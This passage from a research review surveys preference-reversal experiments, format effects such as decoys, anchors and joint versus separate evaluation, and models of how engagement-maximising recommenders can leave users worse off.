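In the middle row, for example, one option is $20 for certain and the other is a gamble with a 20% chance of a large prize, a 30% chance of $20 and a 50% chance of nothing. The odds also mattered, because choices looked more cautious than valuations mainly when the riskier option had a low chance of winning relative to the safer one, as the $-bet does relative to the P-bet.

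The absence of an overall direction is weaker evidence about the classic reversal than it may seem, because the tasks differed. In the original experiments, people put a separate cash price on each of two gambles. In the newer studies, people who compared two gambles adjusted a prize in one until the two seemed equally good. None of the three rows repeats Ana's task. The top row may be the closest, since each valuation there compares a single gamble with a certain sum, and it does show the classic direction.

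Each of these tests also relies on assumptions besides stable preferences, so a rejection could mean that only those assumptions are wrong. O'Donoghue and colleagues found a sign of this in their own data. The median valuation was $2.77 above the average, but the two would be equal if valuations followed a bell curve. They also left out framing bias, which they suspect affects both formats. The newer studies collected valuations with price lists. If people drift toward the middle of a list, as Shubatt and Yang propose, that drift would show up in these tests as a change in preference.

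In the same estimates, choices appear to vary about twice as much as valuations. If preferences are stable, the extra variation must be noise, which would make choice a less precise measure of preferences than valuation. This would count against treating direct choice as the best measure, as some economists do.

### Asking the same people again and again

Repeating the questions shows more directly how noisy people are. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, 184 people considered a P-bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of £50. They chose between the two bets eight times, with other questions in between. They also chose four times between each bet and each of eight certain sums, from £4 to £11. The sum at which a person takes the bet half the time gives a value for the bet based only on choices. Finally, everyone valued each bet directly four times by moving a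 slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention prices, buying or selling.

The range of guaranteed sums was necessary because a single sum can mislead. In an illustration by Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people are indifferent between the two bets and value both at the same amount, but the experimenter offers them a larger sum. They take the money over the P-bet 93% of the time, but over the $-bet only 73% of the time, because they are less sure what the $-bet is worth. On average, noise alone will lead 12 or 13 of them to pick the $-bet over the money, the money over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the $-bet, which looks like a classic reversal. It will lead only two or three to make the opposite three choices.

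When the 184 people valued the bets directly, 118 reversed, all but one in the classic direction. When their values were inferred from repeated choices instead, only 13 ranked the bets differently in the two kinds of choice, 12 of them in the classic direction. An earlier experiment with 101 people and a milder pair of bets gave similar results, with ten reversals, nine of them classic.

Symmetric noise around a single preference can't easily explain that jump. Of the 184 people, 127 chose the P-bet all eight times. Someone who preferred the $-bet would choose the P-bet at most half the time, so the chance of choosing it all eight times would be at most 1 in 256. Nearly all of the 127 must therefore have preferred the P-bet, at least while choosing. If they had kept that preference when valuing, no more than about half of them should have put the higher value on the $-bet, but 102 did. Of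 these, 85 valued the $-bet above £12, the most that the P-bet could pay.

The calculation treats the eight choices as independent. People may have remembered their earlier answers or settled on a rule, which would make them look more consistent than they are. But that would not explain the size of the valuations. People valued the $-bet at £18.32 on average, while the value inferred from their choices was £6.55. The difference of £11.77 is much larger than the average standard deviation of a person's four valuations, which was £4.32.

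Valuations were also consistent with each other. People who valued one $-bet unusually highly nearly always did the same for another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But their valuation of a $-bet was only weakly related to the value inferred from their choices about the same bet (0.17). This suggests that people are consistent in how they value bets and in how they choose between them, but that the two processes are largely unrelated. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which one reveals the true preference.

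A different kind of noise might still cause the reversal. Loomes and Pogrebna discuss a 1986 suggestion that someone unsure what a bet is worth can pick any figure that isn't obviously absurd. That allows figures up to £12 for the P-bet and up to £50 for the $-bet, so there is much more room to guess high on the $-bet. These errors come from uncertainty, but they lean in one direction, so they act as a bias and the 50% limit doesn't apply.

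### Noise in money and noise in chances

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, separated the two influences by changing the units of the answer. Sixty people each made 90 decisions, one of which determined their pay. They valued some bets in cash, as in the classic experiments. In another treatment, they gave probability equivalents for sums of money. Collins and James then fitted a model in which each person has a stable attitude to risk but answers with random error, and used it to predict how often people would reverse.

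With cash valuations, the model predicted about 21% classic reversals and 20% in the opposite direction. The actual figures were 45% and 3%. Noise of this kind could therefore account for most of the total inconsistency but not for its direction. When people gave their valuations as probabilities, the model predicted 23% and 10%, and the actual figures were 17% and 10%. Collins and James conclude that asking for valuations in cash causes the excess of classic reversals and that random error explains the rest.

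The second half of that conclusion is less certain. When people valued the bets in chances rather than cash, each pair of bets could reveal only one kind of reversal, and for four of the five pairs it was the classic kind, so we can't tell from the totals whether noise pushed people equally in both directions. The fall in classic reversals is clearer. For those four pairs, the rate was 32% to 48% with cash valuations and 18% to 23% with chances.

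Answers given as chances agreed more with people's choices, but this didn't make them more sensible, since two formats can agree by sharing a fault. People who answered in chances usually contradicted themselves more often within that format, for instance by ranking one bet above another that had the same prize and better odds.

Collins and James also estimated each person's attitude to risk and how erratically they answered. People who were erratic in one format tended to be erratic in the others, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.64. Their attitude to risk did not carry over between formats, so someone who looked cautious when choosing was no more likely than anyone else to look cautious when valuing.

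### How far noise lets an operator steer

None of these experiments tested whether a company could profit from noise, but the model implies that it could, up to a limit. Suppose Ana prefers the P-bet by 1 unit and the site earns more from the $-bet. With the noise levels in the worked example, a valuation screen would enter her in the $-bet 16% of the time, and a choice screen 40% of the time. By using the choice screen, the site would gain 24 extra $-bets per 100 visits by customers like her. Adding more noise couldn't raise the $-bet rate above 50%. To get her to choose the $-bet more often than not, the site would have to change what she prefers or find a format whose errors favor the $-bet.

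Noise also reduces sales to customers who already prefer the $-bet. A customer who prefers it by 1 unit takes it 84% of the time on the precise screen but only 60% on the noisy one. Suppose 60% of customers prefer the P-bet and 40% prefer the $-bet, each by 1 unit. If everyone gets the precise screen, 43% end up with the $-bet, and if everyone gets the noisy one, 48% do. But if the site can tell the customers apart, it can show the noisy screen to those who prefer the P-bet and the precise screen to the rest. Then 58% end up with the $-bet, even though only 40% prefer it and each customer is still more likely than not to choose the bet they prefer.

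If the Las Vegas players had stable preferences and noise explains their answers, most of them must have preferred the $-bet, because 88% priced it higher. A site that used the pricing screen would then be giving most customers what they wanted, and the choice screen would mislead them.

But for the classic bets, the limit probably offers customers little protection. Among Loomes and Pogrebna's participants who had chosen the P-bet every time, 80% valued the $-bet higher, so switching from choosing to valuing did not simply move them toward even odds. A site that used their valuations would have entered most of them in the bet they had turned down eight times. A site, or anyone checking it, could not tell from sales totals alone whether a format works through noise or through this kind of bias. They would need repeated answers from the same people in both formats.

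## Reversals in the formats that interfaces use

Shopping websites show products in a table or one at a time, let customers pick or remove items, and display prices and star ratings next to them. Psychologists have tested similar formats, mostly with imaginary products and with students or paid online participants.

### A comparison table and a feed

A comparison table shows a shopper products side by side, which is joint evaluation, while a feed shows them more or less one at a time, which is close to separate evaluation. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people ranked the same options differently under joint and separate evaluation. Ana's reversal happened when the response changed from a choice to a price. The reversals reviewed here can happen even when people name a price both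 times and only the other options on the page change.

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) describes an experiment in which 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only the experienced candidate offered $26,800, while those who saw only the candidate with better grades offered $32,700.

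Hsee argues that these reversals happen because some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. When he asked them to rate how clear an idea they had, on a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. An attribute that people can't judge has little effect on what they offer for a single candidate. When they see the candidates side by side, they can compare 70 programs with 10, so experience has more effect on their offers.

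Hsee and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 294 students to rate one university applicant from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam, and the researchers varied both her score and what the students knew about the exam.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher scores are better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
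| The average score is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students with no background information hardly took the score into account. Those who knew the average separated good applicants from bad ones but barely distinguished 1,300 from 1,400. Only those who knew the range distinguished clearly between all four scores. A shop that prints only "above average" next to a product's battery life would presumably produce the pattern in the middle row.

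The CD changers that Sunstein discusses come from the same research. Students who saw both machines would pay $228 for the one with less distortion and $204 for the one that held 20 discs. Students who saw only one machine would pay $212 for the one with less distortion or $256 for the one that held 20 discs. The researchers told other students, in one sentence, that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. This removed the reversal, and these students would pay more for the machine with less distortion whether they saw the machines side by side ($222 against $186) or alone ($222 against $177).

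This result makes it harder to call a single-product page exploitation, because someone who sees only one CD changer lacks facts that someone who sees both has. The seller's fault, if there is one, is withholding a comparison. A feed that shows both machines a few minutes apart, with the same specifications, is a clearer case of exploitation, because the shopper has received the same facts as someone who sees them together and only has to remember them. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as ends of a continuum for this reason. Most of the experiments tested the ends, so the effect of a real feed has to be inferred and is probably smaller.

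In an early experiment that comes a little closer to a feed, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked people to judge settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When people compared two settlements directly, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The share favouring the unequal split was therefore at least 46 percentage points lower with separate ratings, though some of that difference may come from the switch from choosing to rating.

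When people evaluate options separately, they can even value a smaller amount more than a larger one. Hsee (1998) found that people put a higher value on 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup than on 8 ounces in a cup too big for it. They also judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Both results reversed when people saw the two options together. Taste can't explain the preference for the smaller dinner set, since a buyer of the larger one could throw the broken pieces away and still have more intact ones.

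Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 studies with 403 people. They measured effects with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. In separate evaluation, all three effects appeared again, at 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. In joint evaluation, the preference for the larger option was much weaker than in 1998, falling from 0.92 to 0.33 in one study and from 0.37 to 0.09 in another, where it could easily have been chance. The replication calculated its joint figures slightly differently, so this comparison is rough. There is therefore good evidence that people make this mistake when they see only one option. Putting the options side by side may sometimes only cancel the mistake, without producing a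 clear preference for the larger option.

### Picking one option or ruling one out

A streaming service could ask a viewer which of two films to play, or which to remove from her list. Removing one leaves the other, so the questions are equivalent, and she has the same facts either way. If the service used whichever question led her to choose the film it wanted her to watch, that would meet the definition of exploitation.

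The psychologist Eldar Shafir tested such questions in 1993. In his best-known problem, people decided which of two parents should get sole custody of a child. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of the people asked to award custody, 64% gave it to Parent B. Of those asked to deny custody, 55% denied it to Parent B, so only 45% would have given B custody.

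Shafir argued that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject, and Parent B offers more of both. He called an option like this "enriched" and the plainer one "impoverished". His explanation is related to scale compatibility, but here the question draws attention to good or bad features instead of a unit of measurement.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. For the seven problems with two options, the table shows the share of people who ended up with the enriched option, either by picking it or by rejecting the other one.

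| Problem | 1993, picking | 1993, rejecting | 2021, picking | 2021, rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of a child | 64% | 45% | 54% | 53% |
| Holiday destination | 67% | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| University course | 75% | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| First pair of lotteries | 75% | 50% | 82% | 69% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 77% | 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Ice cream flavour | 72% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| Political candidate | 21% | 8% | 9% | 29% |

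In 1993, picking favoured the enriched option in every problem, by an average of about 17 points. In 2021, the average was about 1 point. The effect replicated in the two lottery problems, nearly vanished in the custody problem, and moved 20 points the other way in the vote between candidates. An earlier project in which many laboratories repeated the custody problem also failed to find the effect. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that project's result as small and in the opposite direction.

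Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, object that some of the descriptions have changed meaning since the 1990s, so a feature that once counted against a parent may no longer do so. When they updated the features, they reproduced the original pattern. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, reply that this covered only one of the eight problems, and that Shafir and Cheek had not preregistered how they would select the new features. If an effect appears only after researchers have tuned the descriptions, it is weak evidence of how people choose between two ordinary films on a screen.

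In the 2021 data, Chandrashekar and colleagues found a different pattern from Shafir's. The leading option's advantage was larger when people chose an option than when they rejected one. This fits an account that the psychologist Douglas Wedell called accentuation, in which people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give differences between the options more weight when they choose.

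Decision noise would produce much the same pattern. In six of the seven problems, the share was closer to 50% when people rejected than when they chose, and the majority did not change sides in any of the seven. If a quarter of those asked to reject an option had misread the question and clicked the one they wanted, the shares for the two lotteries and the political candidate would have been 66%, 68% and 30%, close to the actual 69%, 67% and 29%. Excluding inattentive participants did not change the results, which is some evidence against simple carelessness. Yoon (2018), in *Procedure Invariance Violations in Consumer Behavior*, also found that people deliberate more when they reject than when they choose, but a harder question could make people deliberate more and still produce noisier answers.

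Under either account, an operator could sell more of the less popular option by asking customers what to remove, much as the gambling site could with its noisier screen. The unpopular candidate's share tripled in the candidate problem, but the experiments did not test this tactic on real customers.

### A third option that nobody should want

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. One costs $60 and scores 70 for sound, and the other costs $90 and scores 85. The shop then adds a third pair that costs $95 and scores 80. It costs more and sounds worse than the $90 pair, so nobody who prefers cheap, good headphones should buy it. But it sounds better than the $60 pair, so only the $90 pair beats it on both price and sound. This gives a shopper who can't decide between the first two a reason to take the $90 pair.

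The third pair is a decoy, and the resulting shift is called the attraction effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), with products such as cars, beers and restaurants. Most standard models of choice rule it out, because they imply that a new option can take customers from existing options but can't increase any existing option's share.

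In 2014 the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two large challenges to the attraction effect. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect when they described products with numbers, as the 1982 experiment did, but it usually disappeared when people saw a picture or experienced the product. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn made 91 attempts to produce the effect and got a reliable one in 11.

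Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that the effect requires people to notice that one option dominates the decoy, to have no strong prior preference between the other two options, and not to find the decoy so unpleasant that it puts them off similar products. They argued that many of the failed attempts to produce the effect broke at least one of these conditions. Their argument supports the effect as a fact about how people compare options, but it also suggests that the effect matters less in practice, since real shoppers often have firm preferences and often don't notice that one product dominates another.

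Some web pages resemble the 1982 experiment. A table of phone contracts or subscription plans lists a few numbers for each option, and customers may have no strong feelings about any of them. Decoys should work best in these tables and worst among photographs of sofas, although this is an inference from the dispute. Unlike the other formats in this section, a decoy changes the set of options. But the two original headphones stay the same, so a tester can still check whether their ranking changes.

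### Choosing and expecting to be happy

A website can ask a person which of two things she wants or how happy each would make her. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin found in 1991 that the answers can differ. Their students tended to choose a job with a higher salary over one with a lower salary that was still more than their colleagues earned. Other students, asked how happy they would be in each job, tended to favour the lower-paid one. Salary seems to be a good reason for choosing a job, while people think about how their pay compares with their colleagues' when they imagine going to work each day.

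*The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (2017) added prices and used a classic puzzle about gambles. In the textbook version, most people choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so under standard theory the ranking should stay the same.

The experiment, with 158 participants, reproduced this switch in people's choices. The most common happiness ratings favoured the safer gamble throughout, and the most common prices favoured the gamble with the higher average payout. With the textbook numbers, a person following the most common pattern would choose the 20% chance of $4,000 but expect to be happier with the 25% chance of $3,000. None of the participants showed the classic switch in all three formats.

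Expected happiness also depends on whether people see one option or two. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two 2004 experiments on this effect in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. In one scenario, an author might sell 80 or 160 copies of a book. People who considered both figures expected a bigger difference in happiness than people who each considered only one. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists the replication as mixed because only the first experiment clearly confirmed the original results.

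This finding supports Sunstein's warning that side-by-side comparisons can mislead too. It also means that a shopper's choice between two televisions could conflict with her rating, a month later, of the one she bought, even if she made both judgments carefully.

### A number shown before the question

An anchor is a number that people see before they give a number of their own. Yoon describes the best-known anchoring experiment on prices, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in 2003. Students turned the last two digits of their Social Security number into a price, said whether they would buy a product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. A random draw, like the roulette wheel in the 1971 experiment, gave them a reason to answer honestly. Students with higher digits offered more, even though the digits had nothing to do with the products.

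Anchoring has two common explanations. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, as they seem to do with the prize in a $-bet. Or the first question may bring to mind facts that fit the anchor, so that someone who has just considered paying $90 for headphones thinks about their good points.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides) combines 53 studies of buying and selling prices. The average correlation between the anchor and the price people stated was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The anchor therefore accounts for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in people's prices. This effect is moderate, and smaller than the early experiments suggested. Newer studies also tend to report weaker effects than older ones.

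The type of anchor made a large difference:

| Studies | Number | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor openly random | 23 | 0.21 |
| Anchor unexplained | 20 | 0.28 |
| Anchor related to the product | 10 | 0.42 |
| Imaginary purchases | 31 | 0.31 |
| Every participant had a real decision at stake | 8 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 21 | 0.20 |
| Field | 15 | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues found no clear influence of real money on the effect after adjusting for other differences between the studies, although the effect was about half as large with real stakes before adjustment. The real-stakes row includes only eight studies, so a moderate influence would be hard to detect. They also found some signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so 0.27 may be slightly too high, but a formal test was inconclusive.

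The strongest anchors were those that people could reasonably treat as evidence, such as a price that another buyer had supposedly paid. A "was $200" label is this type of anchor. It is more than a change of format, because it gives the customer either accurate or deceptive information. A random number fits the definition of exploitation better because it gives her no information, but it is also the weakest kind of anchor.

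An anchor changes how much people would pay, but that alone doesn't reverse their ranking of products. Suppose Ana would pay $55 for one pair of headphones and $50 for another. If the shop prints "$120" beside both, it may raise what she would pay for each by the same amount. To reverse her ranking, the shop would have to print the number beside only the second pair and raise what she would pay for it by more than $5. Li and colleagues' average includes only each person's response to a single anchor, so it doesn't show how well this would work on a page full of prices. If it did work, the effect might last, since Yoon found in two experiments spread over several sessions that anchors continued to influence what people would pay.

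Recommenders display another kind of anchor, a prediction of how much the user will like something. *To Switch or Not To Switch* (Zhu, Huberman and Luon, 2011) cites a field experiment in which Cosley and colleagues manipulated the predictions shown to users of a film-rating site. Users' own ratings moved toward the false predictions.

Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues studied this more closely in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). People saw a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes raised or lowered, and then rated what they had watched or read. Their ratings shifted in the direction of the distortion and in proportion to its size. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were probably using the prediction as information and not just echoing a number. The system may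 then use these ratings as data about what people like.

This number is more convenient for a platform than a random anchor. It has an obvious reason to be there, and users expect to see it. They can't check it because the platform presents it as a description of their own taste.

### When other people disagree

Zhu and colleagues' own experiment tested the influence of other people's opinions, not of format. Online participants chose between pairs of baby pictures for a product label, or between pairs of small sofas for a friend. Later they saw some of the pairs again, this time with the number of people who supposedly preferred each picture. The researchers had invented the numbers so that two, five, ten or twenty times as many people disagreed with the participant as agreed. They had 433 participants after excluding some people, including those who failed a consistency check.

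People reversed their choice 14.1% of the time when the second question came immediately, and 32.5% of the time when it came about eleven pairs later. People in a comparison group, who saw the same pairs again without other people's opinions, reversed 10.1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute the 22.4-point difference between 32.5% and 10.1% to those opinions.

The 14.1% and 22.4% figures are not quite comparable, because only the second excludes changes of mind that would have happened anyway. The same correction would widen the gap by lowering the 14.1% figure for immediate repeats, though probably only slightly, since few people forget what they clicked a few seconds earlier. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people resist contradicting a choice they have just made, and that this resistance fades as they forget the choice.

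This is social influence because people faced the same choice between two pictures both times, but the second time they also learned what others thought. Someone helping a friend pick a sofa might sensibly give weight to 100 other opinions, though inventing those opinions would be deception. The comparison group gives a cleaner measure of inconsistency because people in it changed their minds in one case out of ten, even with no new information and the same format.

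People reversed their choices most often when five or ten times as many others disagreed with them as agreed, and less often at twenty to one. Zhu and colleagues think people may resist when they feel a crowd is pushing them. An operator inventing opinions would do better with a believable majority than a unanimous one.

### Which effects are worth using

The table puts the effects together. Where the studies report shares of people, the size is a format gap.

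| Formats compared | Size | Kind of goods | Stakes | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side or one at a time | At least 46 points for settlements. For CD changers, a $24 lead became a $44 deficit | Settlements, job candidates, household products | Hypothetical | Errors in separate evaluation replicated in three of three studies, with weaker results side by side |
| Picking or rejecting | About 17 points in 1993 and 1 point in 2021, ranging from −20 to +19 | Custody, holidays, lotteries, candidates | Hypothetical | Two of eight problems replicated, and an updated version of one more worked |
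| Two options or two plus a decoy | Reliable in 11 of 91 attempts in one 2014 series | Consumer products | Mostly hypothetical | Works with numbers, often fails with pictures or real products |
| Choice or expected happiness | The most common answer changes | Jobs, gambles | Mostly hypothetical | Mixed for the related effect of comparing options |
| Low or high anchor before a price | Correlation of 0.27, or 0.42 if related to the product | Consumer products, lotteries, environmental goods | Both | Confirmed across 53 studies, but smaller than first reported |
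| Low or high predicted rating | Ratings shift in proportion to the distortion | Films, television, jokes | Real ratings, no money | Field and laboratory results agree |
| With or without others' opinions (social influence) | 22 points after a delay | Baby pictures, sofas | Hypothetical | Similar in size to classic conformity experiments |

Separate evaluation looks the most useful to an operator because the effects are large, the errors replicate, and hiding a comparison takes no effort. It should work best for attributes that customers can't judge on their own, such as distortion or processor speed, and poorly for those they already understand. Predicted ratings and product-related anchors come next, because their effects have been found outside the laboratory. The effects of decoys and of picking versus rejecting have shrunk the most since the original papers, so an operator who relied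 on those papers would often be disappointed.

But an operator need not rely on papers, because it can try both formats on its own products and keep whichever sells more of what it wants to sell. Changing a screen costs little, and one extra sale per 100 visits adds 10,000 sales over a million visits. A test with about 250 customers on each screen would usually detect a gap of 13 percentage points, like the one for the first pair of lotteries in the 2021 study. Detecting a gap of 1 point would usually take about 40,000 customers on each screen, which a large platform can reach in a day.

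The 2021 replication found an average gap of 1 point between picking and rejecting, but three of the seven gaps were 13 points or more in one direction or the other. A company that tested each product separately could still benefit by asking users to pick where that helped and to reject where it didn't. Some of the apparent gains would be due to chance, and the company would have to retest to find out which. Published averages measure a format's effect when it is used indiscriminately, so they may greatly understate its effect for a company that chooses where to use it.

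## Systems that learn from only one format

A company that tries two screens on its customers can see that their answers differ, but most recommenders learn almost entirely from one kind of response. Suppose one gambling site records only the prices its customers put on bets, and another records only which bets they choose. From Ana's answers, the pricing site would learn to recommend long shots ($-bets), and the choosing site would learn to recommend safer bets. Both sites would probably predict her next response well, because people tend to be consistent within a format, and neither would have any record of a contradiction. If the pricing site also earns more from $-bets, it profits from her inconsistency without anyone there knowing about it.

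Video and social media platforms also learn mainly from one format, engagement, and seldom ask people whether they wanted to spend their time that way.

### Impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or is hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

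In their model, two processes control a user as she scrolls through a feed. An impulsive process, system 1, reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to it, she moves straight on to the next one. If not, a reflective process, system 2, decides whether she stays. System 2 looks ahead and allows for the chance that impulse will keep her longer than she would like. It also decides whether she opens the app at all.

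In the simplest case, the reflective process wants only one item, and impulse continues the session with probability *p* after each item. The user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the expected length of the session is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

This gives two items if *p* is 0.5, five if it is 0.8, and ten if it is 0.9. A platform that raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the length of its sessions, and the user would not have wanted any of the extra items.

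The full model adds three quantities. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective process still wants more. While it does, an item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth *W*. A session therefore has a part that she wants, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, followed by an overrun, in which she gets nothing from the content and loses *W* per item. The overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The expected length of a session is

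1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the user's expected welfare is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If her expected welfare would be negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero. Setting *q* to zero in the formula for length gives the simplest case again. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

### When longer sessions leave users worse off

The table applies these formulas to some invented numbers, with *W* set to 1 and *p* rounded.

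| Content | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.91 | 0.8 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

The platform observes only the number of items. Three of the changes double the length of the session and look identical in its data, although one doubles the user's welfare and the other two halve it. The padded content is like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the model, if the most engaging content leaves the user worse off than the best content available, it must be either more moreish or padded, meaning that it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

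The bottom row shows where a platform ends up if it maximises session length and can change only moreishness. It raises *p* until the user gets nothing from her visits, and if it goes any further, she quits. In the platform's data, engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Real users have different alternatives, so they would leave at different points. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of visitors as well as session length. Longer sessions among fewer visitors are a sign of moreish content.

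Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *v* rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* rises from 0 to 1. The user's welfare then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, when *p* is 0.55 and a session lasts about six items. After that it falls, reaching zero when a session lasts about 20 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to the peak. In the model, it is a good guide throughout if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

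Showing more recommendations on a page also makes an impulsive click more likely. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance of at least one such click is 65% with ten thumbnails and 88% with twenty. But more thumbnails give the reflective process better options when it is in control. In the examples Kleinberg and colleagues calculate, the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though they construct one case where it is lower.

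The model explains how a platform could harm users unintentionally, but it contains no measurements of *p*, *q* or *v* on any real platform. It also treats the reflective process's preferences as the user's actual ones, although Franklin and colleagues point out that not everyone puts their calmer judgement first. The problem it describes is simpler than Ana's, because the user in the model knows what she wants and fails to act on it, while Ana may have no ranking of the bets until someone asks her for one.

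Either way, the platform needs an answer in another format to discover the problem. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to check whether engagement is a good guide rather than to replace it. A platform could ask people how long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. In the model, the average difference is *p*/(1 − *p*), so people who overstay by an average of four items have a *p* of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making it the goal to minimize overstaying, because a platform with no visitors would meet that goal.

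### When the only problem is noise

A recommender that learns from only one format can serve some people badly even if nobody acts on impulse and the recommender has no goal of its own. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) considers a benevolent recommender that gets one noisy measurement of each user's taste and makes its best guess.

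Suppose 80% of a site's customers prefer P-bets and 20% prefer $-bets, and the typical error in a reading is as large as the difference between the two groups. When a reading is ambiguous, the site's best guess is the majority preference. If the errors follow a bell curve, the site would recommend the right bet to 97% of the customers who prefer P-bets but to only 19% of those who prefer $-bets. About 6% of all customers would get a $-bet recommendation, although 20% prefer one.

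Haupt proves that if the noise is symmetric, the minority's option never gets more than the minority's share of recommendations. If readings are more accurate for one group than for the other, that option can get anything from nothing to twice the minority's share. A recommender that is as accurate as its poor data allows may therefore recommend niche options too rarely, so a shortage of these recommendations doesn't prove steering.

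### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Users who dislike what a feed has learned about them can try to correct it by ignoring some of its suggestions. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much they would have to ignore. In his model, the reflective process determines whether the user accepts a recommendation, and the impulsive process determines how long the user then stays with it.

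One of his examples is a person who opens a music service while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Call the singer's music A and the calm music B. Suppose that A holds her for 10 songs on average once she starts it, and B holds her for 4. The algorithm maximises the number of songs played. If she accepts A with probability *f* and always accepts B, recommending A yields 10*f* songs on average and recommending B yields 4. B is the better recommendation for the algorithm only if

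10*f* < 4, or *f* < 0.4.

She therefore has to accept A less than 40% of the time, even if she would enjoy it every time. Suppose that accepting A is worth 4 units to her and accepting B is worth 5. If she turns down A 60% of the time, she loses an average of 2.4 units each time the algorithm recommends it.

Accepting A less than 40% of the time may still not be enough, because at the start of a session the algorithm has only other listeners' behaviour to predict what she wants. Suppose 70% of them are in the mood for the singer and always accept A. Even if the other 30% always refused it, A would average 7 songs per recommendation, against 4 for B, so an algorithm that looked only one recommendation ahead would still start with A. Shirali finds that when other users outweigh her in this way, she should either refuse A every time or accept it every time. A refusal immediately distinguishes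 her from the fans, who never refuse A, while an occasional acceptance makes her look like one of them.

Refusing costs her 4 units once, and then gains her 1 unit on each later recommendation, when she gets B instead of A. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the values of the two kinds of music to her, her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, must be longer than

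*r*(B)/(*r*(B) − *r*(A)).

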